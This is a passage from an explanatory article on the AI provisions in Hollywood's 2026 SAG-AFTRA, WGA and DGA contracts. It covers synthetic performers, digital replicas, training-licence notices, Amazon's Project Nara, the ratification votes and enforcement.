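That depends on what "significant additional value" means, which the two sides did not define. A producer could argue that a cheaper performer adds value by leaving more money for the rest of the film. The union could reply that the saving benefits the company, while the test concerns value to the film. The first arbitrator to choose between those readings will strongly influence how much protection actors get.

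The word "intend" is another weak point, because a producer that changed its plans could claim that it had described its intentions honestly and broken no promise. But the union can seek damages for a violation of any of these commitments, which would make little sense if the statement had no force.

The tax would have been simpler, but a rich studio could have paid it and used as many synthetic performers as it liked. The test makes the cost harder to predict. "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent," Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap. He is probably right about small parts, because few producers would bargain for a month and risk damages to save $5,000 on a role with one scene. A synthetic lead in an expensive series might save enough to justify the bargaining and the risk. The summary of the deal mentions damages but no power to stop a release, so a studio willing to pay could apparently go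 ahead.

Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thought the case-by-case talks would let the union and the studios work out rules on real productions, and that those rules could become more concrete in the next contract.

### A dangerous stunt

Crabtree-Ireland said producers often justify synthetics by pointing to action that is impossible or too dangerous even for a stunt performer. Suppose a courier appears in only one scene of a script, falling from a burning bridge onto a moving train. The producer decides that nobody could do this safely and proposes a synthetic.

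The union could accept that the fall is too dangerous and still object to using a synthetic performer. It would ask why the production could not use a replica of a stunt performer instead. Neither can be hurt, and Crabtree-Ireland sees little difference in what they can do, so the synthetic performer would add nothing to the scene that the replica lacked.

The producer might answer that the test doesn't apply, because no human would "otherwise" have performed the fall. But under the agreement, a digital replica may count as a human performance when the two sides make the comparison, so the union can reply that a human would have performed the role through her replica.

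The choice matters to the stunt performer because a replica generally requires her consent and a synthetic does not. If the fall would have taken two days at $1,500 a day, under the ordinary 2023 rule she would get $3,000 plus any residuals for the use of her replica, and nothing for the synthetic.

However, the 2023 contract exempts some stunts from its rules on using replicas, including those that no person could perform without serious risk to life or health. The Association of Talent Agents lists no change to that exemption. If it still stands, a producer could pay the performer for the time spent scanning her and owe her nothing more for the stunt. The union could ask for a fee while bargaining over the synthetic, but it would have no minimum to rely on. The union's argument for replicas therefore helps performers more when the stunt is difficult but survivable, such as a fall down a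 flight of stairs.

### Cartoons, human voices and crowds

The test applies only to figures that meet every part of the contract's definition. The producer must have made the figure with generative AI for a role in which it has hired no human performer. The producer must have intended the figure to give the clear impression of a real performer, and the figure must do so without being recognisable as a particular one. It must not have a real person's voice.

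| AI-made figure | Is it a synthetic? |
|---|---|
| A lifelike detective with an AI voice | Yes |
| The same detective with a hired actor's voice | Apparently not, because a person voices it |
| A detective who looks like a known actor | No, but the rules on digital replicas apply |
| A talking cupcake in a cartoon | No, because nobody would mistake it for a human performer |
| A silent soldier in a crowd | Unclear, because the producer may argue that he has no "role" |

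The condition about voices, which dates from the 2023 contract, leaves the largest gap. A studio could hire an actor for a few days to record dialogue, then generate the character's face and body for a whole series. The actor would earn a fee for the recording, but the studio could argue that it did not have to justify replacing the on-screen performance.

For soldiers in a crowd, the new terms do not settle the argument over background actors that the old contract left open.

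Voice actors in television cartoons have their own contract, which SAG-AFTRA renegotiated after the live-action deal. Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the new contract includes the AI improvements from the 2026 live-action agreements and keeps the provisions written for animation performers. Members approved it in October, along with a companion agreement for basic cable, as Ray (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. If the company making *Cupcake & Friends* has signed that contract, its terms would govern an AI voice for the cupcake but would not protect the artists who draw her.

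### New rules for digital replicas

Software can now build a replica of a performer from a production's ordinary footage. A producer could argue that a replica made without a scan was not "employment-based" and so escaped the rules for that category. The 2026 agreement closes this possible loophole by counting replicas made from the production's own footage as employment-based, even if the performer was never scanned. This could matter on an Amazon production, since Project Nara already receives camera material through the cloud. Nothing indicates that Amazon has used that material to make replicas.

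The agreement also narrows an exception that lets producers alter a performance without further consent if the scene remains substantially as "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the old wording, a studio that rewrote a scene after filming might have claimed that a new AI-made speech was "scripted" because it appeared in the rewrite. Now only a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts. The separate exception for an "adjustment in dialogue" is not among the listed changes, so there may still be arguments over short additions.

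When an actor supplies their own replica, or a producer obtains it elsewhere, the producer must now pay the actor at least the day performer rate, plus residuals if a human giving the same performance would have earned them. The 2023 contract left the fee entirely to negotiation.

For productions that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027, producers will need an actor's consent to use their replica to dub a performance into another language. A series that starts filming in June 2027 can still use a copy of its star's voice in Spanish without asking. The rule protects the actor on screen but gives no say to the voice actor who would otherwise have recorded the dub. It would not have prevented Amazon's AI anime dubs, which caused offence by replacing the dubbing cast.

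Producers also may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio could have kept filming with replicas of striking performers. The ban does not cover uses that need no consent, such as the exempt stunts. It also applies only to replicas, so the union would have to rely on the value test to oppose a synthetic.

Some of the smaller changes deal with what happens to a replica after a production has made it:

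- Producers must limit access to people with a legitimate business need and make reasonable efforts to prevent copying.
- A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's protections in writing.
- Producers may not use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for anything unrelated to the production, apart from security.
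- Producers may not use a child's replica to depict nudity or simulated sex.

Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" before they ask to scan someone, but they don't have to volunteer it. Nicolas Cage complained in 2024 that he was not sure why *Spider-Noir* needed to scan his body. Under the new rule, an actor in his position who didn't ask for the reason might still not know it.

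### What directors gained

The DGA renewed its 2023 rule that AI cannot take over members' duties and added terms on who controls AI footage. Its guidance for television directors, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), states the principle as "footage is footage", meaning a director has the same creative rights over a shot whether a camera or a computer produced it.

Studios must also tell directors during job negotiations whether and how a project will use AI, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. A director who dislikes the plan, such as one to generate battle scenes with AI, can turn the job down or ask for changes before signing.

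The DGA (2026) described the result as "Director's control over AI-generated footage", but the employer still only has to consult the director before using generative AI for creative elements. The director cannot veto its use. Amazon could therefore decide to generate an army, and although the director would control that footage, the assistant directors who would have managed hundreds of extras might have less to do.

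The studios will also pay for a programme to improve members' AI skills. This suits Amazon, which wants experienced film-makers who can use its tools, and may help directors whose next employer expects them to know how to use AI.

### Licences to train AI

All three unions won a right to know when studios license their members' work to AI companies. Under Article 72 of the writers' contract, a company that sells a licence to train a public AI system on writers' scripts must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any", so writers may receive nothing.

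SAG-AFTRA's clause is nearly the same but covers recorded performances. Studios must also notify the DGA when they license directors' work for training, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA’s board backs tentative contract with major studios*.

The studios refused to promise a share of the revenue. They argued that they had not yet worked out how to make steady money from such licences and did not want to bargain over hypothetical ones, insiders told TheWrap. They could cite Disney's deal with OpenAI, the best-known example, which had recently collapsed. The unions can use the notices to learn what the licences are worth before they bargain again, although the companies may require them to keep the details confidential.

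The writers' clause may also be narrower than the guild's description of it. In its summary for members, the WGA says the new requirements cover scripts and "the produced projects based on those scripts". The contract refers to "literary material", and the summary states that the contract's wording prevails if the two differ. If a studio licensed finished episodes to train a video generator but withheld the scripts, the guild would have to argue that the episodes contained its members' literary material. SAG-AFTRA would have a clearer right to notice, because its clause mentions performances in picture and sound.

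### Why Amazon's own models may fall outside the clauses

The WGA contract and the summary of SAG-AFTRA's deal set almost identical conditions for notifying the union. A studio has to give notice only if it receives compensation for granting a "non-affiliated third party" a licence to train a public-facing, commercially available generative AI system.

Those conditions fit a studio that sells its library to an outside AI company. Amazon also owns a cloud business and builds AI for its own productions, so it can train models without selling its library.

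| How Amazon might use scripts or performances | Would it have to notify the unions? |
|---|---|
| The studio sells an unrelated company a licence to train a public video generator | Yes |
| The studio lets AWS train a model that AWS sells to the public | Probably not, because AWS belongs to the same group |
| The studio trains its own models for Project Nara | Probably not, because it grants no outside licence and the public cannot use Nara |
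| An outside supplier trains a private model for Nara | Probably not, because the model is not public-facing |
| The studio provides training material in return for cheaper software | Unclear, because a discount might count as compensation |

The second case should worry the unions most, because a model that AWS sold to the public could compete with writers and actors just as an outsider's could, yet the studio would apparently owe no notice. The clauses do not define "non-affiliated". In business contracts, an affiliate is usually a company under common ownership or control, which describes AWS. Amazon's investment alone would not normally make OpenAI an affiliate, so a paid training licence to OpenAI would probably require notice.

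This is an interpretation of the wording, and no arbitrator appears to have ruled on it. It also does not show that the studio has supplied AWS with scripts or performances for a public model. The known case is the third in the table, because Amazon has said it trained some of Nara's models on the studio's existing property.

The writers have another way to ask about Nara. They have the right to meet with each company twice a year about AI, whether or not a licence or an outside company is involved. The contract also preserves the guild's right under US labour law to request information it needs to enforce Article 72. The guild could use these rights to find out a good deal about Amazon's tools, but neither entitles a writer to payment for AI training.

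### The votes

| Union | Votes in favour | Votes against | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 90.38% (4,282) | 9.62% (456) | Not announced |
| SAG-AFTRA | 91.42% | 8.58% | 19.25% |
| DGA | "Overwhelmingly" in favour, with no figures | Not announced | Not announced |

The WGA and the DGA announced their own results, and TheWrap reported SAG-AFTRA's. Among actors who voted, approval rose sharply from 78 per cent in 2023, when turnout was about 27 per cent. As a share of everyone who could vote, however, support fell from about 21 per cent to 18 per cent. Opposition fell more steeply, from about 6 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Few members voted against the 2026 contract, but most did not vote at all.

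*Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that a strike had never seemed likely and that everyone expected ratification. That may have kept turnout down. It is harder to tell what voters thought of the AI terms because the actors were also voting on pay and a merger of their pension plans, and the writers were also voting on higher health-insurance premiums.

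The most hostile verdict came from the World Socialist Web Site, whose *Why the Hollywood unions actually "didn't put up a fight" this year* (2026) called the writers' and actors' contracts a "coordinated betrayal" by union officials. The low turnout is equally consistent with disillusioned members and contented ones.

### Four years instead of three

Hollywood's contracts usually last three years. The studios asked for a fourth year to give the industry more stability, and SAG-AFTRA agreed only after the studios made the extra year worthwhile for members, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Christopher Nolan, the DGA's president, told members that a four-year contract was "appropriate and necessary" while the industry was shrinking.

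The WGA told members that its negotiators accepted a fourth year in the contract to get the increases the writers' health fund needed. The fund was in such trouble that a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year to generate enough contributions to cover the average cost of care. The deal should bring the fund $321 million in additional contributions, including $280 million in new money from the companies.

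The main objection to the longer term is that AI changes too quickly. The Seedance clip that alarmed Rhett Reese appeared 27 months after the actors' strike ended, and the actors' new contract lasts 48 months. The studios also avoided the "Tilly tax" and revenue sharing by arguing that the problems were still hypothetical. If synthetic performers or training licences become common in 2027, the unions may have to wait until 2030 before they can threaten to strike for those payments.

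The objection is weaker against the value test, because advances that make synthetics more convincing should also improve replicas. Producers may therefore find it no easier to show that a synthetic adds something a replica cannot. The training clauses do not adjust in this way. Studios will have to notify the unions and talk with them, and that obligation will stay the same however much a licence earns.

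### Enforcement since July 2026

No notice, grievance or arbitration over a synthetic under the new actors' contract appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that producers are complying. The contract had been in force for only five months, so few productions that began under it would have been finished. Producers send their notices to the union, which does not have to publish them, and arbitration is private.

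The AI productions that have drawn the most attention may not test the rules either. A Turkish company produced *Castle Walls* for Prime Video, and a British company is making *Misaligned* with Tilly Norwood in the lead. Nothing public indicates that the SAG-AFTRA contract covers either production.

The training clauses will be even harder to enforce. A union can see a suspicious face on screen and ask who played the part, but it cannot tell from a finished film which scripts or performances a studio used to train a model, so it depends on the studio to report the licence. After the writers' vote, WGA East president Tom Fontana said the guilds would turn to "the core work of enforcing" their contract and would monitor developments in AI.
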